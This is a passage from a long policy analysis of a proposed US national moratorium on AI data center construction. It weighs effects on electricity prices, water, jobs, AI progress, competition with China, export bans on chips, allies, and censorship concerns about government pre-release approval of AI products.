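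Some of the other quotations are weaker evidence. Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, predicted that AI would fully automate most white-collar work within 12 to 18 months. Microsoft sells automation to employers, so his forecast also promotes its products. Omaar is right to that extent, since the bill does not distinguish between admissions and advertising.

Her most important argument was that each fear has its own remedy, and none of them is a construction freeze. For safety, she proposed testing models, hiring people to attack them to find flaws (red teaming), and requiring companies to disclose the results. For power bills, she wanted Congress to fix electricity market design and the rules for dividing costs among customers. For jobs, she wanted Congress to turn data center investment into lasting local industry. Whether she is right depends on how each harm arises.

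### Electricity bills

A large new customer can either raise or lower everyone else's electricity price. Much of a utility's spending goes on lines, substations and power plants, and does not change with the amount of power it sells. Suppose a utility has fixed costs of $1 billion a year and sells 10 terawatt-hours, or 10 billion kilowatt-hours. It must charge 10 cents per kilowatt-hour to cover those costs. A new data center then buys 2 terawatt-hours a year.

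| Cost added to serve the data center | Total fixed cost | Electricity sold | Fixed cost per kilowatt-hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before it arrives | $1.0 billion | 10 terawatt-hours | 10 cents |
| $100 million | $1.1 billion | 12 terawatt-hours | 9.2 cents |
| $300 million | $1.3 billion | 12 terawatt-hours | 10.8 cents |

The price falls if the utility has spare capacity and rises if it has to build a lot. It doesn't change if serving the new customer costs $200 million, or 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, the same as serving the existing ones. An average household uses about 10,500 kilowatt-hours a year, so it would save a little under $90 a year in the first case and pay that much more in the second.

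Until recently, growth in demand more often went with lower electricity prices than with higher ones. Ryan Wiser and colleagues at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and the consultancy Brattle compared retail prices across the states from 2019 to 2024 in *Factors Influencing Recent Trends in Retail Electricity Prices in the United States* (2025). In their regression, a statistical method that separates the effects of several causes, 10 percent more demand went with a price about 0.6 cents per kilowatt-hour lower on average. Where prices rose sharply, the causes included spending on aging lines, wildfires in California, the price of natural gas and some policies that support rooftop solar power.

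In October 2025, a Post news story drew on this kind of evidence to argue that data centers were not to blame for rising prices and that more demand could lower them. Truthdig's critical account, *WaPo Goes to Bat for Data Centers*, accepted that this is true where the grid has spare capacity. The study is also limited because companies like to build where power is cheap and plentiful, so low prices may have attracted some of the new demand instead of resulting from it.

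Since 2024, the cost of securing enough power has risen in the region with the most data centers. PJM runs the grid there for about 67 million people in Washington, DC, and 13 states, including Virginia. It holds auctions to pay power plants to be available in a future year. Every plant it selects gets the same price, set by the most expensive one it needs. In most of the region, that price rose from $28.92 per megawatt-day for the year starting in June 2024 to $269.92 for the next year. It then reached a cap of about $330 in each of the next two auctions.

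Monitoring Analytics, the independent firm that oversees PJM's markets, recalculated the auctions as if there were no data centers, existing or forecast. It attributed $9.3 billion, or 63 percent, of the cost of the $269.92 auction to data centers. Over the three auctions, the figure was $23.1 billion, about half of the total. That comes to roughly $115 a year for each person in the region, though businesses pay part of it. These costs began to reach bills in June 2025, after the period that Wiser and colleagues studied, so their results do not conflict with the monitor's.

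Truthdig repeated a Bloomberg finding that wholesale power near data centers cost as much as 267 percent more than it had five years earlier. But the comparison starts in 2020, when the pandemic had pushed wholesale prices unusually low, and wholesale power is only one part of a household's bill.

Truth on the Market compared blaming data centers for the whole increase to blaming a heavy truck for exposing the weakness of a neglected bridge. It argued that moratoria leave the shortage "intact" because they neither build generators nor speed up PJM's slow process for connecting new ones. This goes too far, because a shortage is the gap between demand and supply, and a halt would limit growth in demand, just as keeping new trucks off a weak bridge protects it during repairs. A national halt would probably hold down PJM's auction prices for a few years. The site also argued that demand may move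 elsewhere, but this applies much more to a local moratorium than to a national one.

Still, the halt would be a crude tool. It would leave existing data centers running, though they account for part of the monitor's $23.1 billion, and it would stop projects in states with spare capacity where a new customer would lower everyone's bills. Under Omaar's more precise alternative, the data center in the example would pay the whole $300 million itself, and other customers would go on paying 10 cents.

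However, billing a data center for its own lines and plants does not fix the PJM auctions, because a higher auction price applies to power for every home and business. To prevent that increase, regulators would have to make data centers bring their own new power plants or switch off when supplies are short. Technology companies have pledged to pay for their own power, which partly addresses the problem, but new plants can also do harm. McKibben, in *My native intelligence considers AI data centers*, warned that developers who bring their own generation mostly choose gas turbines, with little concern for local air or the climate.

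The sponsors are therefore right about bills in PJM's region but wrong to treat the problem as national. The problem could grow. Virginia's legislative audit commission estimated in 2024 that data center growth could add $14 to $37, before inflation, to the monthly bill of a typical Dominion Energy household by 2040.

### Water

The Post's charge of exaggeration is strongest on water. The *2024 United States Data Center Energy Usage Report*, by Arman Shehabi and colleagues at Berkeley Lab, used equipment shipments and models of cooling systems to estimate that US data centers directly consumed about 17 billion gallons in 2023. Public water systems supply about 39 billion gallons a day, according to the US Geological Survey's most recent full count, for 2015. At that rate, the data centers' direct use for the year equals less than half a day's public supply, or about 0.12 percent of the annual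 total.

Data centers also use water indirectly, through evaporation at the power plants and reservoirs that supply their electricity. Shehabi and colleagues put this indirect use at 211 billion gallons, twelve times the direct figure. Most of this water comes from outside the town where the data center stands, and indirect use would fall if more of the electricity came from wind and solar.

National averages do not help a town with a small water supply. In The Dalles, Oregon, Google's data centers used more than a quarter of the city's water in 2021, according to city records that The Oregonian obtained after a legal fight. McKibben cites a data center in Pennsylvania that will use 40 percent of its town's excess water. That is a share of the town's surplus, not its total use, but the town would need that surplus for new houses or a drought. Demand also peaks on hot days, when cooling systems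 evaporate the most and residents water their gardens.

Other environmental claims have weaker evidence. National Review's *How the Left Convinced Americans That AI Data Centers Are the Root* discussed a paper claiming that the land around data centers warms by an average of 2°C after they open. It quoted the writer Andy Masley, who thinks the researchers mostly measured the warming that happens when any roof replaces grass. His explanation is good, and a useful study would have to compare data centers with warehouses of the same size.

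A national halt suits water use least of all the harms, because a town beside Lake Michigan and a town in the Arizona desert have very different amounts of water to spare. Local authorities can limit withdrawals, charge large users more or require recycled water. Developers can also use sealed cooling systems, which evaporate little or no water but often need more electricity. One of the conditions for lifting the moratorium gives affected communities a veto. That would help towns like The Dalles, and Congress could pass it without stopping construction anywhere else.

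### Jobs

Data centers create a lot of construction work but few permanent jobs. Virginia's audit commission found that a typical large building takes 12 to 18 months to construct, with about 1,500 workers on site at the peak, and then employs about 50 people full-time. If the site averages 750 workers over 18 months, construction provides about 1,100 years of work, which the permanent staff would need more than 20 years to match.

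A halt would therefore end most of the industry's local employment at once. Data centers also probably won't anchor local industry, as Omaar hopes they will, because a building with 50 employees does not need many suppliers. Tax breaks further reduce the public benefit. AI Now Institute's *The Problem of Data Centers* reported that the few states to have calculated their returns lose 52 to 70 cents on every dollar of sales tax they exempt. States can end those exemptions without banning construction, as Washington State did this year for replacement equipment. In *A Data Center Moratorium Won't Solve the Problems Proponents Say It Will*, Kimball predicted that developers there would now look elsewhere.

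Sanders worries more about the jobs that AI will replace, but the bill's findings overstate at least one example. They refer to Amazon's "plans to replace at least 600,000 warehouse workers with robots," whereas Gairola describes internal documents about avoiding as many as 600,000 future hires. Avoiding a hire still means one fewer job, but it doesn't involve dismissing anyone.

The evidence on AI and employment was mixed in 2025. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), by Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues at Stanford, used records from ADP, the largest US payroll company. It found that employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI, such as software development and customer service, had fallen 13 percent relative to less exposed work. Older workers in the same occupations had no such decline. The same year, Martha Gimbel and colleagues at Yale's Budget Lab found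 that the mix of occupations across the whole labor market was changing only slightly faster than when computers and the internet arrived. Both results can be true if AI first affects hiring for entry-level jobs, which are a small part of the total. Both also predate a year of rapid progress in AI, so neither can disprove the sponsors' forecasts.

The Examiner's editorial argued that technology always destroys some jobs, as cars destroyed blacksmiths' jobs, and creates better-paid ones "over time." The original Luddites' experience shows how long that can take. The economic historian Robert Allen has found that British wages barely grew in the first decades of the nineteenth century, while output per worker rose substantially. Nichols, in *As AI Breathes Down Our Necks, It's Time for a Luddite Renaissance*, describes the Luddites as skilled workers who used machines themselves and turned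 to sabotage after Parliament and their employers had rejected petitions for better pay. The new mills made many of them poorer, as they had predicted, though their great-grandchildren were richer.

The critics' own argument about prices suggests that a halt would give these workers some protection, because employers would have less reason to replace people with advanced AI if it became scarce and expensive. The Post's opinion pages cannot easily claim both that a halt would put AI out of reach for ordinary people and that it would do nothing to slow automation. But the protection would be accidental and temporary. Companies could still use the AI they have, and a laid-off bookkeeper would get nothing from the halt itself. Purser proposed broader unemployment insurance and support for skilled trades, which would help the bookkeeper whatever the cause of her layoff.

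### What a halt would do for AI safety

The bill's sponsors put the safety of humanity first, so what matters most is whether the moratorium would address that harm. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Sanders pitches bill to block data centers* (2026) reported that Sanders chose data centers to slow the technology down. Purser called this a "double-bank shot," a billiards shot that must bounce off two cushions. The government would regulate buildings to limit compute in order to slow the growth of AI's abilities.

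Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the compute used to train leading models was growing at least fourfold a year. Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024) that better methods halved the compute needed for a given result about every eight months, which is nearly a threefold gain a year. Together, the two trends made training about eleven times more effective each year. By a rough calculation, if compute stopped growing and methods kept improving at the same rate, an elevenfold gain would take about two years and four months instead of one year.

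On those assumptions, a halt would cut the pace of progress by more than half, a larger slowdown than critics usually acknowledge. The actual effect could be smaller or larger. Companies could train larger models for a while by diverting chips from serving customers, and AI systems that help with research might speed up improvements in methods. But researchers need compute to test new methods, so a shortage would eventually slow that work too. Even a column on ArcaMax that opposed the moratorium accepted that AI would grow at a "slower, more expensive rate in the U.S."

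Construction might also move abroad. Purser cites Singapore, which paused new data centers from 2019 to 2022 over energy and land. Microsoft, Google and Amazon have since committed billions of dollars to Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia. The precedent is only partly relevant, because Singapore is a small city-state that does not control the supply of chips, while American companies design most of the best ones. The bill's export ban uses that control to keep companies from moving. Purser replied that American leverage over chips is eroding, and that Congress should not waste it pressing its own union and environmental rules on other countries.

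Even a successful delay helps only if someone uses the time. During a halt, companies could design new sites, order equipment and improve their methods, then build quickly once it ended. AI's abilities might then jump, leaving regulators less time to react than they would have under steady growth. Purser asked what Congress planned to do with the extra time. She would rather Congress protect employees who report dangers and fund a government institute with the power to require tests of advanced models.

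Other writers who share Sanders's fears also criticized the bill. Shakeel Hashim, editor of the AI policy newsletter Transformer, wrote in *AI populism's safety problem* that it was "not a well-thought-out piece of legislation." He noted that the bill never defines "safe" or "effective" and has no plan for reaching an international treaty. He also observed that Ocasio-Cortez used "existential" at the launch to describe harms already under way, not human extinction. Hashim concluded that people worried about extinction are a very junior partner in the coalition against AI and may lose out when its members have to compromise.

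These writers agree with Omaar that the moratorium is a poor remedy, but most of them want stronger AI rules than she proposed. Testing a model and publishing the results can reveal that it is dangerous, but someone must also have the authority to stop the company from releasing it, and her statement doesn't provide for that.

### Leverage and the lifting conditions

Supporters reply that critics are judging the moratorium as a remedy when it is meant as a bargaining tool. Jacobin's *Stop the AI Build-Out, Start the Fight* calls a moratorium "the only leverage we have" to bring AI under democratic control. Companies can now keep building if Congress does nothing, but under the bill that inaction would cost them billions of dollars and give them a reason to lobby for a law on AI instead of against one. On this view, a halt that saves no water in Michigan still succeeds if it forces Congress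 to act.

Targeting data centers also makes political sense, because voters can see a data center and object to it, while few can picture a model evaluation. The Washington Examiner's *Luddites are winning the data center debate* (2026) cited polling in which about 70 percent of people opposed a new AI data center in their area and 27 percent favored one. A reader replying to Purser argued that the bill could introduce people who care about electricity costs to the larger risks of AI, because it takes their concerns seriously. *Why not take the AI fight to the ground*, a post on the forum LessWrong, does not consider a moratorium good policy but would tolerate parts of one to strengthen the movement against AI. Hashim, despite his criticism, thought populism might be the only way to get extinction risk onto the agenda.

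Purser feared that the alliance could also backfire, because a bill from two of the best-known progressives in Congress would turn AI safety into a left-wing cause just when it needs Republican votes. The New Republic's *What Bernie and AOC Get Wrong About Data Centers* supports a halt but similarly warns that partisan framing would split the local groups in which conservatives and progressives have worked together.

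The leverage argument also has a weakness, because a Congress willing to impose the halt would probably have the votes to pass at least some of the AI laws directly. Supporters can answer that a majority may agree on a halt well before it agrees on detailed rules, and that a credible threat can win concessions even if the bill never passes. Pallone's threat of a national halt might work this way, since Democrats won the House in November.

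*Writers Keep Trashing Sanders's Data Center Bill* also defends the bill by arguing that its critics have not read it. It claims that Congress could end the moratorium by passing just one of eight realistic kinds of law, such as a ban on subsidies. That misreads the U.S. Senate text, which does allow "1 or more laws," but the phrase refers to the number of statutes, and even a single law would have to meet every condition for lifting the moratorium. The post also faults a New York Times essayist for writing that the moratorium would last until AI posed no threat to "the future of humanity." The essayist was closer to the text than the post is, because the bill uses those words in its condition on pre-release approval.

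A better version of this defense relies on the bill's conditions for lifting the moratorium, which Omaar's statement does not mention. She wrote that a bill aimed at safety would focus on testing models, and one aimed at electricity bills would change who pays for the grid. The conditions would require similar measures, since the government could hardly review AI products before their release without testing them, and it could not keep data centers from raising electricity bills without new rules on costs. But the bill specifies only the results and leaves a later Congress the hard part of working out how to achieve them.

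The long list of demands also weakens the sponsors' bargaining position. Technology companies could accept federal testing or pay for their own power plants, but they cannot promise that AI will displace no workers. If meeting some of the demands gains them nothing, they will put their money into repeal. They would have a reason to negotiate if Congress could lift the halt once they accepted pre-release approval and paid in full for their power.

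## The Blaze: "shut down", and the China argument

The Blaze covered the moratorium bill on 25 March, the day Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez announced it, in a short news report by the staff writer Carlos Garcia. The full headline of *'We are totally unprepared'* (2026) refers to a "law to shut down future AI data centers." Most of the report is accurate. Garcia explained that the sponsors wanted a pause to give Congress time to pass more regulations, quoted Sanders three times, and listed data center opponents' concerns about water, electricity, chemicals and the lives of nearby residents. He did not write that the bill would switch off AI or close a working data center.

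Garcia's slant shows in his word choice and ordering. His first sentence says two "leftist members of Congress" "aim to shut down" data center construction. "Shut down" usually refers to something already running, so a hasty reader could think he meant existing data centers too. The sentence also says the sponsors claim that data centers destroy "American attention spans." This condenses a February interview in which Sanders worried about AI's effect on young people, and the bill does not mention attention spans. The article ends with Senator John Fetterman, a Pennsylvania Democrat, saying "A moratorium is China First." Garcia left out the export ban, which matters a great deal to Fetterman's argument, and the conditions for lifting the moratorium.

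### How close the bill comes to a shutdown

Existing data centers could keep running, so no chatbot would go offline on the day the bill took effect. Later effects would depend on how broadly the government interpreted "upgrading," which the bill does not define.

The bill probably forbids operators from replacing Nvidia's Blackwell chips with its next generation, Rubin, because Nvidia sells its most powerful systems as complete racks of 72 chips and the U.S. Senate text counts racks as part of a data center. Nvidia claims that Rubin delivers 5.4 times the performance per megawatt, according to Epoch AI. If "upgrading" meant only adding buildings or power supply, an operator with a 100-megawatt site full of Blackwell chips could swap them and get more than five times the compute from the same electricity. The moratorium would then be a fairly weak limit on compute.

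If operators could still replace failed chips with identical ones, capacity would stay level until chipmakers moved their factories to new models, which they do within a few years. Capacity would then shrink. At an illustrative failure rate of 5 percent a year, a site would have 86 percent of its chips left after three years and 77 percent after five.

Demand would keep growing in the meantime. If it doubled every year while capacity stayed level, after two years the existing chips could do only a quarter of the work customers wanted, not counting any gains from more efficient software.

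AI would lose much more capacity from data centers that never opened than from chips that wore out. Researchers measure this capacity in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia's 2022 H100 chips needed to match a site's computing power. Epoch AI found that the record for a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, and it now stands at about 1.1 million. Meta's Hyperion project in Louisiana, which the bill's findings describe as the size of Manhattan, is due to reach 3.7 million in early 2028, but the bill would stop work there. "Shut down" therefore fairly describes what would happen to the construction business, while AI itself would stop growing and gradually begin to decline.

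### Who made the China argument

Democrats were among the first to argue that a moratorium would help China. Fetterman, who also used the phrase "China First," wrote that he refused "to help hand the lead in AI to China." Daly reported that Fetterman agreed with Interior Secretary Doug Burgum, who had called a moratorium a "surrender flag." Mark Warner of Virginia, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, called the idea "idiocy" at a conference that day. "A data center moratorium simply means China is going to move quicker," he said, according to Axios' *Sen. Warner calls AI data center moratorium championed by AOC "idiocy"* (2026). Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute told Reason that the bill was a "declaration of war on computation in America" and suggested renaming it the "Hand China the Lead on AI Act."

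None of the three explained in those remarks how China would benefit. Conservative opinion pages gave more detail. Ross Marchand of the Taxpayers Protection Alliance had responded to Sanders's video in December, in Townhall's *Bernie Sanders' Data Center Ban Would Cripple America and Empower China*. He argued that the United States had nearly $500 billion of private investment in AI, more than the European Union, Canada, Britain, Japan and China combined, and more than 4,000 data centers, and that it would cede this lead if it stopped building. The Washington Examiner's *America's AI doomers are doing Beijing's work* contrasted the bill with policy in China, where local governments cut electricity costs by up to half for AI data centers that use Chinese chips.

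Others worried more about investment and jobs. Austin Gae of the Advancing American Freedom Foundation, a conservative group, wrote in The Washington Times (2026) that a halt would send capital and jobs to the Nordic countries and India. Garret Graves, a former Republican congressman from Louisiana, argued in Townhall (2026) that the bill would eliminate the jobs its sponsors say they want to protect.

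These writers tend to treat three claims as one: that China would overtake the United States, that capital would leave, and that American security would suffer. Any one of them could be true without the other two.

### Would China overtake the United States?

China starts a long way behind in compute. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (2026), Ben Cottier and Lynette Bye of Epoch AI estimate that one of China's largest AI data centers, which Huawei runs at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, has 81,000 H100-equivalents of compute. They counted the cooling units in satellite images, used the units' capacity to calculate how much power the servers could draw, and judged which chips were inside from estimates of Huawei's chip sales. Colossus 2, the record-holding SpaceX site in Tennessee, has about 14 times as much compute. The Horinger estimate is rough, with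 a likely range of 36,000 to 141,000, but even the top of that range is only an eighth of Colossus 2's compute.

Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) projects that the site will grow to 141,000 H100-equivalents by early 2028. Even if Colossus 2 received no more chips, Horinger would then be an eighth of its size. TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans 160,000-chip Huawei cluster in Inner Mongolia* (2026) describes a large project planned by DeepSeek, one of China's leading AI developers. Each of the 160,000 chips has about half the arithmetic performance of an H100, so the cluster would equal roughly 80,000 H100s, about the size of Horinger today.

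The Examiner article also claimed that Chinese projects can go from planning to operation in months while American ones take years. Epoch AI's records do not support this for the largest sites. Buildings at Horinger, in China, have taken about two years on average from the start of shell construction to full operation. Colossus 2, in the United States, went from no working AI chips in early September 2025 to 280,000 H100-equivalents by mid-October, less than eight months after Epoch AI's record of the site begins.

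China's main constraint is its supply of chips, and a halt in America would not relieve it. American export controls keep the most advanced chipmaking machines out of China, and Huawei is also short of high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that feeds data to an AI chip fast enough to keep it working. Huawei will make about 1.5 million AI chips this year against Nvidia's 5.9 million, and Huawei's chips are much weaker. In *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, Somala and Bye (2026) estimated that Huawei's output provides about one twenty-fifth as much total compute as Nvidia's, or 880,000 H100-equivalents against 23 million.

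Under the bill, however, Nvidia's output would matter much less, because its customers could not install the chips in American data centers. A fair test would compare the American chips already in place with a growing Chinese stock. If only half of Nvidia's 2026 output reached the United States before the freeze, the American stock would be 11.5 million H100-equivalents, excluding older chips. If Huawei doubled its output every year, about as fast as its chip count grew this year, its total since the start of 2026 would be 2.6 million by the end of 2027 and 6.2 million by the end of 2028, and would pass the American figure during 2029. That total also excludes older Chinese chips.

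The calculation leaves out the chips that Google and Amazon design for themselves, which would lengthen the time China needs to catch up, and Huawei's Chinese competitors, which would shorten it. Doubling is also an optimistic assumption for Huawei. Epoch AI expects that the company's output could stay around 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028 if it had to rely on Chinese-made memory alone. A halt of a year or two would therefore shrink the American lead without ending it, contrary to Thierer's prediction. But the bill has no expiry date, and its conditions are so demanding that a halt could last much longer, in which case his prediction is plausible.

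Warner's version depends on what "quicker" means. China would certainly build faster than the US if the US stopped building, but not faster than it does now. It might even slow down, because section 4 of the bill would cut it off from American AI chips entirely. The US already restricts these sales, but an administration can loosen the restrictions. The Council on Foreign Relations calculated that selling China three million H200s, an older Nvidia chip, in 2026 would give it more computing power than it could produce at home until 2028 or 2029. An H200 does roughly the same amount of arithmetic as an H100, so such a sale would provide more computing power than three years of Huawei's current output. The bill would forbid the sale unless China adopted laws comparable to those the bill requires for lifting the moratorium.

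None of the critics quoted here mentions this. On chip sales to China, the bill is stricter than any policy that leaves the decision to the president, and the sponsors could fairly say that a president who approves such sales does more for Chinese AI than their export ban would. But the ban covers hardware and not its use over the internet, so the bill itself would not stop a Chinese company from renting American chips in an existing data center.

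### Would the investment move abroad?

Companies are already building very large AI data centers in other countries, which at first seems to support Gae's argument. The table gives Epoch AI's estimates and projections for some of these sites, with Horinger and the two American sites for comparison.

| Site | Country | Late 2026, in H100-equivalents | Next projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | United States | 1.1 million | None listed |
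| Meta Hyperion | United States | None yet | 3.7 million, January 2028 |
| Stargate UAE | United Arab Emirates | 250,000 | 2.0 million, January 2028 |
| DayOne Nusajaya | Malaysia | 490,000 | None listed |
| Start Campus Sines | Portugal | 32,000 | 470,000, September 2027 |
| Huawei Horinger | China | 81,000 | 141,000, February 2028 |

The Stargate UAE data center, which will serve OpenAI, is due to become almost twice the size of today's largest American one. Nat Purser of Public Knowledge wrote in Asterisk that Middle Eastern data center capacity was expected to rise from 1 gigawatt to 3.3 gigawatts in five years, and that Saudi Arabia had set aside $40 billion for AI. If Congress stopped data center construction in the United States and did nothing else, much of the investment would probably go to countries like these.

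Gae's article does not mention the bill's export ban. Under it, Nvidia could not ship chips to the Emirates, Malaysia, Portugal or India for use in an AI data center unless those countries had laws comparable to the conditions for lifting the moratorium. A developer could build a data center in any of them but would have almost no chips to put in it. Huawei is not a ready substitute. Shilov (2026), in *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*, reported in September that the company had put off selling its AI chips abroad because it could not make enough for customers at home.

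The jobs would therefore mostly disappear instead of moving to countries such as India, at least while the export ban held. Gae and Graves are right that a great many construction workers would lose their jobs under the halt. Gae put the workforce for a single data center at about 1,500 during construction and 100 to 200 afterward. The construction figure agrees with Virginia's legislative audit, but the post-construction figure is two to four times the audit's.

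The ban might not hold everywhere. The Secretary of Commerce would decide which foreign laws are "comparable," and the bill gives no standard. A secretary who wanted to help the Emirates could accept a decree on AI safety and a few labor rules as comparable. Smuggling is another way around the ban, and Epoch AI's estimates of Huawei's production already include some smuggled memory.

To receive American chips, a foreign country would need laws like the lifting conditions, but not a moratorium. If Portugal passed such laws before Congress did, American companies could build there but not in Ohio. The faster other countries did what the sponsors want, the more investment would leave the United States, which is close to what Gae predicted.

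### Security and the allies

The security claim has the widest support. Fetterman repeated it in August, after Pennsylvania's governor restricted data centers. He wrote that "AI supremacy and energy dominance underpins our national security," according to the Washington Examiner's *Fetterman rejects data center and AI 'doomsdaying' after Shapiro executive order*. Another Townhall column warned that the bill would weaken the country against a government "that treats AI as a weapon of global influence." This could be true even if China did not overtake the United States, because an American advantage of two to one is worth less than one of ten to one, particularly in fields such as cyberattack and cyberdefense, where the side with more compute can run more AI agents at once.

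The bill's text has no exception for military sites, which creates a security problem. The Pentagon could not build or upgrade its own AI data centers, even those that handled only classified work. Congress could fix this by adding a one-sentence exception.

The export ban would cause a harder problem because it treats allies and rivals alike. Britain, Japan, Germany and South Korea do not meet all the conditions, so they would lose access to new American AI chips on the first day. The ban also covers servers, so an operator in Frankfurt could not import a replacement for one that failed, while an operator in Texas could probably replace it with an identical one. European capacity could therefore begin to shrink before American capacity did.

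The United States needs some of these countries to keep its existing controls on China working. A Dutch company, ASML, makes the most advanced chipmaking machines, Japanese firms make other essential equipment, and most of the world's high-bandwidth memory comes from South Korea. Their governments have gone along with American restrictions on China, sometimes reluctantly and at a cost to their own exporters. They would have much less reason to do so if Washington cut them off too. If the Netherlands began licensing exports of ASML's best machines to China, Huawei would escape the limit that matters most in Epoch AI's forecasts.

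The two halves of the bill would also close most of the market for advanced AI chips, because American data centers could not install new ones and foreign data centers could not buy them. Nvidia would lose most of the income that funds its next designs. Epoch AI expects Huawei to stay three to four years behind Nvidia through 2030, but it assumes that Nvidia will keep improving its chips on schedule. Allies would have a strong motive to develop their own chips, and Huawei would find eager customers abroad once it could meet demand in China.

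Purser's objection to pressing American union and environmental rules on other countries also applies to allies. She suggested in Asterisk that Congress could adopt aggressive chip controls without those conditions. A government might well agree to test dangerous models in return for chips, but it is much less likely to rewrite its labor law, and the bill would require it to do both before it could get the chips.

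### The sponsors' answer

The sponsors reject the goal of winning a race with China. The office of Sen. Bernie Sanders presented the export ban as a way to "stop a global race," in which the winner might be "the first to build an AI that destroys the planet." If advanced AI could escape human control, an escape in Inner Mongolia would threaten Americans about as much as one in Tennessee, and a race that pushed both countries to cut corners would make both less safe.

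In late April, Sanders brought American and Chinese researchers together in Washington to try to show that cooperation is possible. Xue Lan, a professor at Tsinghua University in Beijing, conceded that the two countries are rivals but argued for "safe zones" in which they could work together on AI safety. Max Tegmark of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology objected to using China as an excuse for chatbots that harm young people, according to Axios' *Sanders splits with Washington on AI arms race with China* (2026). His objection is reasonable, since a rule against harmful chatbots for children would barely weaken the US in any contest with Beijing. The Townhall column reported complaints that the Chinese guests had helped "legitimize China's AI playbook."

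Two weeks later, the *Sanders Statement on Upcoming U.S.-China AI Talks*, from the senator's office, set out what he wanted from talks between President Trump and Xi Jinping: "redlines" for dangerous AI behavior, drawn up by scientists; safe and effective models; and progress toward a treaty to ban superintelligence. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, which tries to win conservatives over to AI safety, told Axios that the US must negotiate "from a position of strength."

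A treaty would need a way to catch cheating, and Cottier and Bye's work on Horinger suggests this is at least partly feasible. Large AI data centers need so much cooling that outsiders can find them from space and roughly estimate their capacity. Finding out what the chips are doing is harder. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the US government cannot tell how China uses its compute without something like a "Know Your Customer" rule, which would make sellers and cloud companies check who their buyers are.

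The bill would stop American data center construction without a treaty in place and rely on its export ban to pressure other countries to follow. The ban would have the least leverage over China, the country that matters most, because China already does without most of the chips the ban would withhold and its own industry can supply some of what it needs. The ban would affect Britain and Japan far more, but neither is close to overtaking the United States.

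China could also meet some of the conditions in its own way. It already requires companies to pass a government security assessment before they offer many generative AI services to the public, so it is arguably closer to pre-release approval than the United States is. But the Communist Party is very unlikely to accept independent unions or a local veto over construction in exchange for Nvidia chips.

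If China refused, the US would have given up its fastest means of staying ahead and received nothing in return. Amodei and Hassabis would support a slowdown only if other countries joined it. A bill closer to their position would start the American halt only after China had agreed to a matching one that inspectors could check. Sanders could reply that nobody will negotiate seriously while construction continues, and that someone has to stop first. That reply is more convincing if the American lead is large. On current figures, the US could probably stay ahead through a halt of a year or two while it found out whether China would join, but the bill sets no date for construction to resume if China refused.

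## The Dossier: government approval of AI as censorship

Most critics of the moratorium bill objected to its halt on construction. *'Safe and Effective'*, an article in Jordan Schachtel's newsletter The Dossier, is more concerned with one of the conditions for ending the halt, which is that the federal government review and approve AI products before companies can release them. Its full title calls the moratorium campaign "a Trojan Horse for Political Censorship." The article came out in the five weeks between the bill's introduction and a panel discussion that Sanders held on 29 April 2026, which it mentions as upcoming.

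The argument has four premises and a conclusion:

- The bill demands that the federal government approve AI products before release.
- It names no agency to do this and does not define "safe and effective."
- Officials with this power could withhold approval from any model whose answers they disliked, for instance on climate change or elections, and would never have to ban it.
- The export ban would pressure other countries to adopt the same system.
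- Therefore censorship is the real aim, and the data center moratorium is a "cudgel" for achieving it.

The premises support a claim about risk but not the conclusion about motive. Officials could abuse a badly written approval law even if its drafters cared only about safety.

### What the bill requires

The Dossier quotes the approval condition accurately but then describes a "government licensing office" that every model, feature and release would have to pass through. The bill creates no such office. Companies would need approval only if Congress passed a second law, which would have to name an agency and set the products covered, the test for approval, the time limit for reviews and the appeals process. If Congress never passed that law, construction would stay frozen, but companies could keep releasing models trained in existing data centers without approval.

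Censorship is therefore more remote than The Dossier suggests. But the condition would still influence the second law, because companies that wanted to build would press Congress to pass a law that met it. The condition is also very broad, covering "artificial intelligence products" of any size and for any use, which taken literally includes a spelling checker. "Every feature" probably exaggerates what Congress would enact, but it is a fair reading of the wording.

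The Dossier is also right that the bill doesn't limit what counts as a threat to "the future of humanity." It could have said more about another phrase in the same condition, "the health and well-being of working families." An official could apply that phrase to a model that helps employers cut staff or a chatbot that argues against raising the minimum wage.

Section 4 of the U.S. Senate text would start the export ban on the day of enactment, before the United States had any approval law of its own. The Dossier has this order backwards, expecting the United States to adopt pre-release approval and then press other countries to copy it. A better objection is that the bill would let a country escape the ban with "comparable" laws without requiring those laws to protect free expression. A government that screened chatbots for political loyalty could count the screening as its review.

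The Dossier adds that approval would be "anti-competitive by design." Approval could plausibly reduce competition. If an application cost $10 million to prepare, it would use up half the money of a start-up with $20 million, but add only 1% to the expenses of a company that had spent $1 billion training its model. Congress could avoid this by exempting small models, though the condition as written has no exemption.

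### "Safe and effective"

The Dossier links the phrase "safe and effective" to the COVID-19 pandemic, when officials used it to promote vaccines. By then it had been the American legal standard for new drugs for decades. Manufacturers have had to show since 1938 that a new drug is safe. In 1962, after the sedative thalidomide caused thousands of birth defects abroad, Congress also required them to show that it works.

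Drug law gives the phrase a fairly definite meaning. The manufacturer must supply "substantial evidence" from well-controlled studies. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a statutory deadline, though its reviews often take longer. If the FDA rejects an application, the company can ask for a hearing and then go to a federal appeals court. The moratorium bill borrows the phrase but includes none of these rules.

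Some people who want approval for AI have the full drug process in mind. In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) suggest that regulators could follow an AI model through stages like those the FDA uses for drugs, from laboratory research through human trials to monitoring after sale. They also draw on aircraft certification and nuclear licensing. Scher works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded, so the pair are sympathetic to strict controls.

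The comparison with drugs works better for safety than for effectiveness. A drug has a stated use, so reviewers can test whether a blood pressure pill lowers blood pressure, but a chatbot has many uses, such as debugging software and discussing abortion. Officials could not decide whether it was "effective" at discussing abortion without deciding what a good answer was. Congress could drop the word "effective" and lose little, because customers can judge for themselves whether a chatbot is useful, though not whether it would help a stranger make a virus.

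### When the government licenses speech

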